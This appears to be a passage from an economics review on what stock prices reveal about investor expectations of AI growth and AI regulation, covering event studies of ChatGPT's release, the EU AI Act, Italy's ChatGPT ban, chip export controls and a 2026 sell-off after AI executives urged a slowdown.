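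AI agents wrote Chen's paper, apart from the preface and most of one appendix. They worked from an outline of a page and a half and revised the text repeatedly until it passed most of a set of 25 tests. Chen chose the best of five drafts and corrected a handful of errors by hand. According to the preface, a proposition about when households would rather block AI development is wrong as written, because it holds only without extinction risk. The share prices don't depend on this proposition. The paper's formula for other shares, worked out by hand, gives 13.3 at a 1% chance, as in the table. The formula for AI shares is a rough approximation. It gives 76, nearly three times the exact answer of 26.5, because it ignores that AI companies have less room to grow after each singularity.

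### Which companies gained from ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let economists see which companies investors expected to benefit. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, measured how much of each US company's work a tool like ChatGPT could speed up. They had an OpenAI model review 19,265 task descriptions from a database of occupations and judge whether such a tool could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. They then used millions of public staff profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, to work out which occupations each company employed. By this measure, IBM was the most exposed of the largest US companies.

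Eisfeldt and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by exposure and calculated the return from buying the most exposed group and short-selling the least exposed. This strategy earned more than 0.4% a day in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release and over 9% by the end of March 2023. A revised version of the paper puts the two-week gain at 5%. The gap between the groups kept widening for several weeks, which suggests investors took time to work out what ChatGPT meant for companies.

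The gains were uneven. Publishing, information and computing companies rose, while finance and transport companies fell. But within finance, the companies most exposed to AI did much better than the least exposed. Among property and rental companies, the most exposed did worse, and Eisfeldt and colleagues suspect investors expected newcomers to displace them.

Exposure alone doesn't show whether investors expected AI to make workers more productive or to replace them. Companies' later behaviour points to replacement. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, summarises a later version of the paper, which found that exposed companies earned more and posted fewer job openings, and that analysts raised their forecasts of these companies' earnings but not of their sales. The revised paper by Eisfeldt and colleagues also supports replacement, and finds that the effect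 was larger for companies with a lot of data.

If a company's profits rise because it pays fewer people to produce the same amount, shareholders gain at least partly at the workers' expense. Chen's households want to insure against this kind of shift. Such a gain doesn't require faster economic growth, and it is also modest. A 5% difference in share prices would fit a 10% chance that AI makes the exposed companies worth 50% more, or a 50% chance that it makes them worth 10% more.

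### What the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter use companies' spending on data centres to estimate how much more productive managers believe AI has become. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. They are forecast to spend about $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that they will spend $1,090 billion in 2027, bringing the total for 2024 to 2027 to $2,452 billion.

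The calculation assumes that companies invest until the last dollar just earns its required return. If AI becomes B times as productive, they then want B times as much equipment. The equipment wears out at a rate of 25% a year, so spending of $155 billion in 2022 would have maintained a stock of $620 billion. Over the four years companies replace a quarter of the old stock, expand to the new level and then replace a quarter of the new stock three times, so

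2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75B).

This gives a B of about 2.7. Nearly half of the total is the estimate for 2027, and none of the five companies has published a forecast for that year. The same calculation for 2024 to 2026 alone gives about 2.0.

Managers can be wrong about this. Wachter and Wachter give the example of the fibre-optic cables that companies laid in the late 1990s for demand that never came. Each company may also be spending as if it will win most of the market, which they cannot all do. When Wachter and Wachter treat each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor, the factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Companies may also be spending partly to prepare for later advances, in which case AI has improved less so far than the calculation suggests.

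An AI sector 2.7 times as productive would add only about 5% to US output by 2030, because the sector is still small. Wachter and Wachter get larger gains by assuming a 50% chance of another productivity increase of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. One more increase raises the gain to about 20%, and two raise it to 58%. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so these outcomes are illustrations, not investors' forecasts. Even a 58% gain over seven years is a little under 7% a year, far below the 30% a year in Chow and colleagues' definition of transformative AI.

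Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate expectations for the years after 2030. The S&P 500's price-dividend ratio was 94, so dividends were 1.06% of the price. Adding the 2.7% yield on 30-year TIPS to an assumed risk premium of 5% gives a required return of about 8%. Since the ratio equals 1/(r − g), where r is the required return and g is dividend growth, dividends must grow by about 7% a year. Dividing this growth rate by the gain from one leap gives a 4% yearly chance of a leap.

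This estimate is fragile. If the risk premium were 3%, the same share prices would imply growth of about 4.6%. Share buybacks also raise the dividend on each remaining share without any growth in total dividends. And Wachter and Wachter use the 7% as the growth rate of the AI sector alone, although it comes from an index of 500 companies, many of which have little to do with AI.

The required return may also change with growth, as it does under the Ramsey rule. Wachter and Wachter treat it as fixed by investors around the world when they derive the 7%, but later they calculate how AI would change it, setting σ to 1. In the most extreme case, where AI makes up the whole economy and relative risk aversion is three, expected growth and the required return both rise by about 3.7 points. Half a point of the rise in the required return comes from the safe interest rate and just over three points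 from the risk premium. The price-dividend ratio stays at 49.5 whatever investors expect from AI. If this calculation is right, the S&P 500's high ratio isn't evidence of how much growth investors expect.

### AI shares against other shares

Chow and colleagues concluded that forecasting transformative AI from share prices was "simply futile". The best reply came from a commenter whose tweet they had cited. He agreed with nearly all their objections but thought they applied mainly to the stock market as a whole. He had suggested watching chipmakers relative to other companies. If investors came to expect transformative AI soon, chipmakers would probably be more profitable than the average company, whatever happened to interest rates. Most are listed and hard for a private competitor to replace. He added that Nvidia had risen about 161% in less than a year since his tweet. Chow and colleagues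 had advertised a 162% return from betting on higher interest rates, but over a much longer period.

Comparing two groups of shares removes much, but not all, of the effect of interest rates. Suppose σ is 0.5, ρ is 3%, the economy grows by 2%, and AI companies' dividends grow one point faster than the economy. AI shares then trade at 25 times dividends and others at 20, a gap of 25%. If economic growth rises to 5% and AI companies' dividends still grow one point faster, the ratios fall to about 14.3 and 12.5, and the gap shrinks to 14%. This happens because more of an AI company's dividends lie in the distant future, so a higher interest rate lowers its share price by a larger percentage.

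Comparing companies by their exposure to AI can still reveal reactions to news that a whole index doesn't show. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500 around releases of new AI models. But in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found that shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7% in the five days around releases by the leading laboratories. They measured exposure by how closely a company's share price had moved with growth in worldwide AI use. Their weekly data on use came from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of global use.

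The most exposed fifth of companies also beat the least exposed fifth by an average of 60 basis points a week between January 2024 and April 2026, and by 34 when Borri and colleagues left out the weeks of major releases. This fits poorly with the idea that people buy AI shares mainly as insurance, because investors should accept lower returns on an asset that protects them. But 60 basis points a week is about 37% a year, far too much to be an ordinary reward for risk. Over such a short period, investors more likely kept raising their expectations of AI profits. Growing demand for insurance would also have pushed prices up, so these returns don't rule out Chen's explanation.

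Relative prices show what share of the economy's profits investors expect AI companies to receive, but not how fast investors expect the economy to grow. If σ is 1 and ρ is 3%, AI shares with the same one-point lead in dividend growth would trade at 50 times dividends and other shares at 33 times, whether the economy grew by 2% or 30% a year.

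## Event studies of AI regulation

Share prices can also show how investors react when a government acts on AI, and economists have run event studies of several such actions. Few of these studies cover AI laws themselves, and some prominent bills have not been studied this way.

### From a price to an abnormal return

The researcher takes a stretch of ordinary days before the event and fits a line through the daily returns of a share and of the market:

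R = α + β × (market return) + ε.

Here β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, α is its average return when the market is flat, and ε is everything else. Researchers differ in the period they use to estimate α and β. The teaching text *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses about a year of trading days ending two days before the event. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of index eligibility rules, ends the period 30 trading days before the event, which helps keep leaks out of the baseline.

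The abnormal return on a day in the window is then

AR = R − (α + β × market return).

On Monday 10 October 2022, the first trading day after the US government announced broad limits on sales of advanced chips to China, Nvidia fell 3.36%, its rival AMD fell 1.08% and the S&P 500 fell 0.75%, according to Asia Business Daily. Assuming α is zero and β is 1.8 for both chipmakers, the market's decline alone would have lowered each stock by 1.35%. Nvidia's abnormal return is therefore −2.0%, and AMD's is +0.3%, even though its price fell.

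Researchers add up the abnormal returns over the window to get the cumulative abnormal return, then compare it with the variation on ordinary days. Suppose Nvidia's abnormal return typically varies by 2.5 percentage points from day to day. A one-day fall of 2.0% would not be unusual, and over three days the typical variation grows to 2.5 × √3, or 4.3 points. Researchers can therefore rarely detect an effect of a few percent from one company's stock.

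Averaging over many companies works less well for a law than for company news, because a law affects all the companies on the same day. If the abnormal returns of 30 chipmakers were independent, their three-day average would have a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, and a 2% fall would be convincing. If the correlation between those returns is 0.2, the standard error is 2.1 points, and a 2% fall could easily be due to chance.

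### Laws that arrive in pieces

Suppose a bill would cut the value of a share from $100 to $90, and investors think it has a 60% chance of passing, so the share trades at $94. If the bill passes, the price drops to $90. An event study would measure a fall of 4.3%, less than half of the law's full 10% effect. If the bill fails, the price rises by $6. The expected price change before the vote is zero, since a 60% chance of losing $4 balances a 40% chance of gaining $6.

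A researcher who sees only the 4.3% fall has to guess the earlier odds, which is the problem of probability multiplied by loss again.

| Odds before the vote | Full cost of the law that fits a 4.3% fall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 6.0% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 90% | 31% |

One remedy is to add up the reactions at every stage. If the odds of passage go from zero to 20% when a senator introduces the bill, to 60% after a committee vote and to 100% on passage, the share loses $2, then $4, then $4, for the full $10. This works only if the odds never move between the dated stages, but they often do. Each extra window also brings in more unrelated news.

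A newly introduced AI bill usually has low odds of becoming law. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* counts 1,116 AI-related state bills introduced between 2020 and 2025, of which 175, or 16%, became law. The introduction of a typical bill should therefore move prices by less than a fifth of the law's full effect, and prices should already reflect most of that effect by the time a bill reaches the governor's desk.

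The CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, shows how hard it is to guess which stage of a law's passage will move share prices. Kovács and Szunomár (2026), in *A technológiai háború nyertesei és vesztesei*, studied leading chip companies around five dates. Their shares did not react significantly when the Senate and the House each passed an earlier version. They rose on 19 July 2022, when Senate leaders announced that they would attach the text to a bill the House had already passed, a procedural move that made the law much more likely. They then fell briefly when President Biden signed the act on 9 August. Both chambers had passed it by then, so the signing revealed almost nothing new about the subsidies, and the fall more likely had another cause, such as traders selling once the wait was over.

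Leaks are another difficulty. Comincioli, Donadelli and Rizzati (2025), in *Weapons and wealth*, found that European defence shares made especially large gains before the EU announced its Readiness 2030 defence plan. A window that opened on the announcement day would have missed those gains. Starting the window earlier captures more of the leak's effect, but lengthening it from three days to twenty makes the noise about 2.6 times as large.

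Investors may also treat one law as a sign of others to come. Shi, an economist who studied the EU's tax on carbon-intensive imports, attributes part of the share price reaction to changed beliefs about later climate policy, including the end of free emission allowances. A reaction to an AI law could likewise include the expected cost of stricter laws later.

### The EU AI Act

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF working paper, compares companies' returns around the European Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021. Companies with both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher returns than others. The paper calls their advantage "jurisdictional capital", meaning experience with EU rules that makes new ones easier to handle. The effect was stronger for AI uses that the act classes as high-risk, and for companies that had stable, concentrated EU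 business or had complied with similar rules before. Company size, general exposure to foreign markets and lobbying did not explain it. These companies later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors had less of a base there, which supports the idea that investors foresaw the advantage.

The result shows only how companies fared relative to one another. If the experienced ones had lost 1% of their market value and the rest 2%, the experienced ones would still have done better, even though the proposal had hurt both groups. The result therefore indicates which companies investors thought would cope best, but not whether they expected the act to help or hurt companies overall.

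The April 2021 proposal also differed from the law the EU passed in 2024. After the release of ChatGPT surprised European policymakers, they added a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models, as *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes. Investors in April 2021 could hardly have priced in those rules, because ChatGPT did not yet exist. By January 2026 the EU was considering a delay, which Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) called understandable but damaging to the EU's credibility as a rule-setter. An investor in 2024 who expected such delays would have marked shares down by less than one who expected the law to apply as written.

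Another way to look for the AI Act's effect is to measure how share prices react to companies' own AI announcements. Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026), in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, collected 526 such announcements by STOXX Europe 600 companies from 2015 to 2024. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.176%, a small but statistically significant fall. Investors reacted less badly when the company named a specific technology, worked with AI specialists or made the announcement after ChatGPT came out. References to EU rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference. Kurter and Bhatti, in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, found no significant effect on average in 138 announcements by 53 large British companies.

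The null result on the AI Act is weak evidence that investors were indifferent to it. A company that mentions the act in a press release tells investors nothing new about the law, so the share price should already reflect any cost. The test may also be too imprecise to detect a small effect. Suppose 50 of the 526 announcements mentioned EU rules and three-day returns typically vary by 2 percentage points. The study could then reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.55 points, three times the average reaction.

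### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and the ban lasted about four weeks. The authority did not consult the people affected or elected officials, as Jeremy Bertomeu complained to his university's news service (WashU, 2023). The odds of a ban therefore went from almost nothing to 100% in a day, which makes the episode unusually useful to researchers.

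*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compares Italian companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe before and during the ban. The asset manager Mirova summarises the results. Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI lagged their European matches by about 8.7%, or 9.2% after allowing for differences between industries. The gap was larger for younger and smaller companies. Buying the most exposed companies and short-selling the least exposed lost about 1.5% in three days and 5.48% over the 20 trading days that spanned the ban.

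The AI Act proposal changed the odds that companies making or deploying AI systems would face new duties, which they would have years to prepare for. The Italian ban took ChatGPT away from its users overnight but required no paperwork from them. Share price reactions to the ban are therefore evidence of how much investors thought access to ChatGPT was worth to ordinary companies, but they provide little evidence about the cost of complying with an AI law.

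A fall of 8.7% is suspiciously large if it measures only the value of the tool during the ban. If a share is worth 20 times yearly profit, a month's profit is about 0.4% of its value, so even a company that earned nothing during the ban should have lost far less. Other AI tools also stayed available (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*), and some people could get around the ban with a VPN, software that hides a user's location. Investors may have feared that the ban would last or that Italy would restrict AI in other ways. In that case the fall mixes the value of the tool with a forecast of policy, which makes the ban a less clean experiment. The gap also widened slowly, from 1.5% to 5.48%, which fits badly with one surprise on one day. Investors may have taken weeks to work out which companies were exposed, or something else may have hurt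 those Italian companies that April.

The ban also affected the supply of information to the market. Analysts based in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast than foreign analysts who covered the same company, and issued forecasts 29% less often. Bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which traders will buy and sell, widened. Investors value shares a little less when they are harder to trade, which may explain some of the fall in share prices. The later journal version by Bertomeu and colleagues, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, focuses on the analysts.

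GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* recounts how a US export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to cut off its new Fable model for everyone, including users in the United States. The cutoff was as sudden as the Italian ban, but it left no unaffected country for comparison. A researcher would instead have to compare companies that used the model to different degrees.

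### Opportunity against regulatory risk

Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, argues that AI affects share prices through two opposing channels. Companies just starting with AI ("AI Starters") mostly stand to gain from progress, while those that already depend on it ("AI Elites") have more to lose from regulation. Shen sorted US companies into five groups by their exposure to AI, measured as the share of AI-related words in their quarterly earnings calls, and tracked their abnormal returns for ten trading days after each of four events.

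| Event | Most exposed minus least exposed fifth | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's election win, November 2016 | −0.75% | −0.89 |
| Biden's election win, November 2020 | −0.27% | −0.45 |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | +1.49% | 2.72 |
| Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023 | −1.84% | −2.49 |

A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 are usually called significant. Consistent with the theory, the gap after the executive order shrank when Shen excluded the largest fifth of companies, and the gap after ChatGPT's release shrank when Shen excluded the smallest fifth.

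The −1.84% is still weak evidence. The test covers a single date, and the Federal Reserve meeting on the first two of the ten days could also have moved exposed companies' shares. The order's main duties fell on developers of the most powerful models, while the industries with the highest average exposure on Shen's measure include education, insurance broking and local passenger transport. Shen also uses company size as a stand-in for experience with AI, so a large company new to AI would count as established. A president can cancel an executive order, as Trump did in January 2025, so investors had reason to price in its effects only for the years they expected it to last.

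Shen's theory also predicts that large exposed companies should earn higher average returns as a reward for bearing the risk of regulation. Between 2009 and 2023, the most exposed tenth of companies outperformed the least exposed tenth by 0.96% a month when companies were weighted by size. With equal weights, the gap was −0.32% and not significant. The size-weighted gap could instead reflect investors repeatedly raising their expectations of AI profits, as could the returns that Borri and colleagues measured. Most of the estimated rewards became insignificant under a method that allows for risks the other tests leave out. Shen attributes this partly to having only 168 months of data.

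### Chip export controls

The best evidence on any AI-related policy comes from US export controls, because the government has imposed them on many different dates. The Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence, which it usually refuses. It added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to them in May 2019 and the chipmaker SMIC in December 2020. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) matches the Chinese companies on these lists to their American suppliers, yielding 250 events involving 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022.

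The study estimated each share's normal behaviour from 150 to 50 days before a listing and followed it from 10 days before to 20 days after. Its models adjust for market movements and for the usual differences in return between, for example, small and large companies. Suppliers' shares fell by an abnormal 2.5% on average in the 20 days after the listing, mostly in the first few days. The abnormal return in the ten days before was −0.6%, which is not distinguishable from zero, so there is little sign of leaks. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all suppliers together lost about $130 billion.

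The companies' later results support the investors' judgement. Suppliers' revenues fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% compared with similar exporters. They did not find replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries within three years. They also dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list, perhaps fearing that these customers would pass the goods on. Forced or nervous selling may have caused some of the fall in share prices, since Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in a separate paper that fund managers responded by selling shares of other exporters to China.

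These listings cover telecoms, transport and electronics as well as AI chips, so the 2.5% is not an estimate for AI policy alone. The October 2022 rules, which restricted exports of advanced chips to China as a whole, are more relevant to AI, but no event study of them appears to exist. The single-day figures for Nvidia and AMD can't replace one, because the government announced the rules on a Friday and some of the reaction may have come before the following Monday. *Chip companies are already slumping* (Carpenter, 2022) also describes an industry that was in trouble before the announcement.

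### Laws without an event study

California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety obligations on developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on Sunday 29 September 2024, one day before his deadline. There appears to be no event study of the bill or the veto, and there are good reasons to expect that one would find little. Linklaters, a law firm, describes weeks of uncertainty before the decision, so investors had time to form a view. Fortune (2024) reports that Anthropic helped obtain amendments under which a company would be punished only if its model harmed the public, which lowered the bill's expected cost. Two of the companies with the most at stake, Anthropic and OpenAI, had no listed shares. Newsom also signed 17 other AI bills that season.

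If the bill would have reduced a listed developer's value by 1%, and investors saw a 50% chance of a veto, the veto would have raised its share price by about 0.5%. If the share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a researcher would need around 36 such vetoes, on separate dates, to detect the effect with any confidence.

There seems to be no event study of the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on 1 July 2025 to strip a budget bill of a provision that would have restricted state AI laws. If investors expected the provision to be defeated, they learned little from the result. The vote also left states free to keep legislating, and they had already filed more than a thousand AI bills that year, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (2025). It therefore changed the odds of many possible laws at once, and an event study could at best have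 measured their combined effect.

There also seems to be no event study of the state laws that followed. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report the most dangerous incidents within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar requirements and a 72-hour limit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes both, and notes that a federal executive order of the same month generally cannot override such laws without an act of Congress. Publishing a plan and reporting incidents costs a large company very little compared with its market value, so even a completely unexpected law might not have detectably moved its share price.

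### When regulation raises a share price

Even a clear share price reaction would be hard to interpret. In a hypothetical market, three large companies earn $30 million a year each and five small ones earn $2 million each. If a mild rule costs every company $1 million a year, they all stay in the market and the large companies' profits fall by 3%. If a strict rule costs every company $3 million a year, the small ones leave because they would lose money, and the large ones split the $10 million a year that the small ones earned. Each large company then earns $30.3 million after paying for the rule, 1% more than before. The large companies' shares therefore fall on news of the mild rule and rise on news of the strict one.

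If only the large companies are publicly traded, an event study would rank the two rules in the wrong order. Export controls are a real example of a restriction that helps competitors. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) found that when the United States put a Chinese company on its export-control list, the company's American suppliers lost value and its Chinese suppliers gained, presumably because investors expected the Chinese suppliers to take over the business.

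Stricter regulation can help the surviving companies only up to a point. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which one provider supplies an AI model to companies that build products on it. Without regulation, those companies invest too little in safety. A moderate minimum standard is beneficial and makes the provider invest more as well, but a standard that is too strict can force the provider out of the market, leaving its customers without a model to build on.

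A law that removes legal uncertainty can raise share prices even if it drives no companies out of the market. Suppose a share pays a dividend of $5, growing by 4% a year, and investors require a return of 9%, including half a percentage point for legal uncertainty. The share is worth 5/(0.09 − 0.04), or $100. If a new law cuts dividends by 5% but removes the uncertainty, the required return falls to 8.5% and the price rises to 4.75/(0.085 − 0.04), or about $106. Investors require this extra return only if the uncertainty affects many companies at once, because they can diversify to avoid a risk specific to one company. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) gives this as a condition for any AI risk to affect required returns, and lists regulation and lawsuits among the ways such a risk could affect share prices.

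The reaction of share prices to a law depends on what investors expected as well as on the law itself. If investors feared a ban and the government announced a licensing scheme instead, shares would rise even if the scheme were burdensome. The higher returns of experienced companies around the AI Act proposal could reflect an advantage over competitors, relief that the proposal was no worse, or both. To separate these explanations, a researcher would want to know how the value of companies with neither experience nor lawyers changed, but many of those companies have no share price.

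## The share falls of autumn 2026

Over one weekend in September 2026, the heads of three AI companies called for slower AI development, and AI shares fell the following Monday. Because the call came from companies rather than a government, the episode is a hard test of whether share prices can reveal what investors expect governments to do.

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed independent monitoring of models while companies develop them, rules for the whole industry, and global regulation, according to *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised independent evaluators much the same access as employees. Elon Musk of SpaceX also agreed. Investors could not trade until Monday, so they had time to consider the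 news first.

### Monday's closing prices

Reports of the fall differ mainly because some used midday prices. *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (CBS News, 2026) first reported the Nasdaq Composite down 1%, and later down 147 points, or 0.6%. The Associated Press's closing report, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026), also gives 0.6%. The index closed at 26,186 after losing 1.3% early in the day. The S&P 500 fell 0.5%, although more of its stocks rose than fell.

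Companies that supply AI data centres did much worse. Nvidia lost 3.4%, and AMD lost 4% according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). In South Korea, the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung also fell, SK Hynix by more than 6% and Samsung by more than 4%. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7% in Tokyo according to the AP, though The News International reports 13%.

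### From the fall to a probability

Suppose investors sold Nvidia only because they now thought a binding slowdown, one that companies could not opt out of, was more likely. If such a slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 30%, a 3.4% fall implies that investors raised their estimate of its probability by 3.4/30, or about 11 percentage points.

Some of Nvidia's 3.4% fall came from the fall in the wider market. With the β of 1.8 assumed earlier, the S&P 500's loss of 0.48% accounts for 0.9 points and leaves an abnormal return of −2.5%. The right β is uncertain, however. Nvidia rose 2.2 times as much as the index on 17 September and fell 2.8 times as much on 23 June, and using those ratios as β would make the abnormal return −2.3% or −2.0%. Nvidia is also a large part of the index. If its weight is 8%, its own fall caused more than half of the S&P 500's loss, and measuring it against the other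 companies in the index gives an abnormal return of about −3.0%.

| Cost to Nvidia of a binding slowdown | Rise in probability, from the 3.4% fall | Rise in probability, from the 2.5% abnormal fall |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 23 points | 17 points |
| 30% | 11 points | 8 points |
| 60% | 6 points | 4 points |

Other companies' shares narrow the range a little. Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials, which design chips or make the equipment for producing them, fell by between 7.1% and 9.7%, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026). A company can't lose more than its whole value, so if the slowdown alone explains the 9.7% fall, and investors had given it almost no chance before, the probability of a slowdown must have risen by at least 9.7 percentage points. Nvidia would then lose at most 35% of its value (3.4/9.7) in a slowdown, which rules out the bottom row of the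 table.

But the same reasoning shows that the slowdown can't explain everything. An 11-point rise would account for SoftBank's fall only if a slowdown left the company nearly worthless. SoftBank also had another reason to fall. Altman had said that weekend that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public, which would delay SoftBank's return on its investment.

The estimate is uncertain even for Nvidia. If its daily abnormal return typically varies by 2.5 points, as the earlier example assumed, a drop at least this large happens on about one trading day in six.

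### Slowdown, danger or expensive shares

Investors may have sold because they expected a law regulating AI, or expected the laboratories to agree to hold back. They may also have become more afraid of AI itself. The week before, an Anthropic researcher had resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). Or investors may have been taking profits on shares that many already thought too expensive.

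These explanations predict different patterns across companies and bonds.

| What investors worried about | Chip companies | Large cloud companies | Software companies | Treasury yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A binding slowdown | Fall | Hold or rise | Rise | Little change |
| Extinction | Fall | Fall | Fall | Rise |
| Expensive AI shares | Fall | Fall | Little change | Little change |
| Higher interest rates | Fall | Fall | Fall | Rise |

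Large cloud companies can gain from a slowdown because they buy the chips. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, said that if progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centres and collect the income from those they had. Software companies, whose shares had tumbled earlier on fears that AI-powered competitors would undercut them, would gain time.

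Prices on 14 September fit the first row best. That morning Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, while Amazon fell 1.6%. At the close, the S&P 500 sector that contains Alphabet and Meta was up 2.79% (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026)). Autodesk, Intuit and Adobe gained between 5% and 8%. If the chance of a slowdown rose by 11 percentage points, Microsoft's gain implies that a slowdown would make the company worth about 14% more. That is plausible, because Microsoft could cut its spending.

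Chip shares had also fallen on 23 June, when investors worried about debt-funded AI spending and the Federal Reserve. Nvidia lost 4.1% that day and an index of chip companies lost 7.9%, but Alphabet fell too, by 1% (The Star's *Wall St falls on chip selloff, AI spending fears* (2026)). A single earlier day is a weak basis for comparison. Investors who sell shares that have done well often buy ones that have done badly, which could also have lifted software companies in September.

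Bond yields offer little evidence that investors feared extinction. Adding 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of extinction should raise yields by about 10 basis points, but the ten-year yield rose by only 2, from 4.96% to 4.98%, on a day when the oil price was pushing it up anyway. The resignation was also public by 9 September, so investors had days to react to it before the weekend. Both facts are weak evidence against investors having taken extinction seriously, because few of them could profit from trading on it.

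Share prices can reflect a danger that people would survive. Amodei warned in his essay that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and on Monday the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta rose between 12% and 14%. For an 11-point rise in the chance of a slowdown to explain these gains, a slowdown would have to more than double their value, and I can't think of a reason why it would. Far more likely, investors believed the warning and expected businesses to spend more on cybersecurity.

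The weekend's statements included news about the technology as well as about policy, so part of Nvidia's fall may have been unrelated to a slowdown.

Share prices can't show whether investors expect a law or voluntary restraint, because both would cut orders for chips. Luria doubted that there was any restraint to price in, since the laboratories had not announced a halt to training. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, did not expect a massive slowdown either, because leading laboratories had just committed to large new building projects, but he called the debate a significant new risk for chip companies. His view roughly amounts to a small rise in the probability of a large loss.

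### Trump's reply and the rest of the week

President Trump responded on Monday by writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and he later told an AI conference that fears of a robot takeover were a hoax. He can veto federal laws until his term ends in January 2029, so it is hard to believe that the chance of a binding federal law before then rose by 11 points that day. Investors who feared regulation were probably thinking of later years, other governments or American states.

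Nvidia was down more than 3% on Monday morning and closed down 3.4%, so Trump's reply did not visibly lift the stock. Investors may have expected such a reply. The Nasdaq recovered half of its early loss, but Choe attributes that to easing oil prices and gains outside AI.

The Federal Reserve dominated the news after Monday. On Tuesday the S&P 500 fell another 0.52% and the Nasdaq 0.84%, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributes to expectations of a rate rise. The Fed raised rates on Wednesday, and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost 631 points (Dittman 2026, *Dow Falls 631 Points After Fed Hikes Rates*). On Thursday Nvidia gained 2.54% and the Nasdaq closed at 26,418, above its level before Amodei's essay. *纳指涨超430点！资金回流半导体板块，芯片股大幅反弹，金银收涨* (楚楚 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, links the rebound to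 falling bond yields, so the rebound is poor evidence that investors had stopped worrying about a slowdown.

Monday 14 September is a fairly clean event for comparing groups of companies, since oil and interest rates can hardly explain why chip companies fell while their biggest customers rose. It is less clean for interpreting the size of any one company's fall. A window of three days or more would also include the rate rise.

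### The White House Accord

Investors were already buying AI shares again when Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher as investors buy AI stocks; Microsoft rallies* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both gained in the week to 25 September, helped by talks between the United States and Iran. The Nasdaq reached a record close on 6 October.

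Share prices kept rising despite any cost investors expected from the Accord. But the Accord is poorly suited to an event study, because the companies had to agree to the text before they signed it, so the news could leak. Voluntary commitments can also move share prices in both directions, because they cost companies money but may make a binding law less likely. A small price change could mean that investors ignored the Accord or that these two effects cancelled out.

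### The sell-off of 5 November

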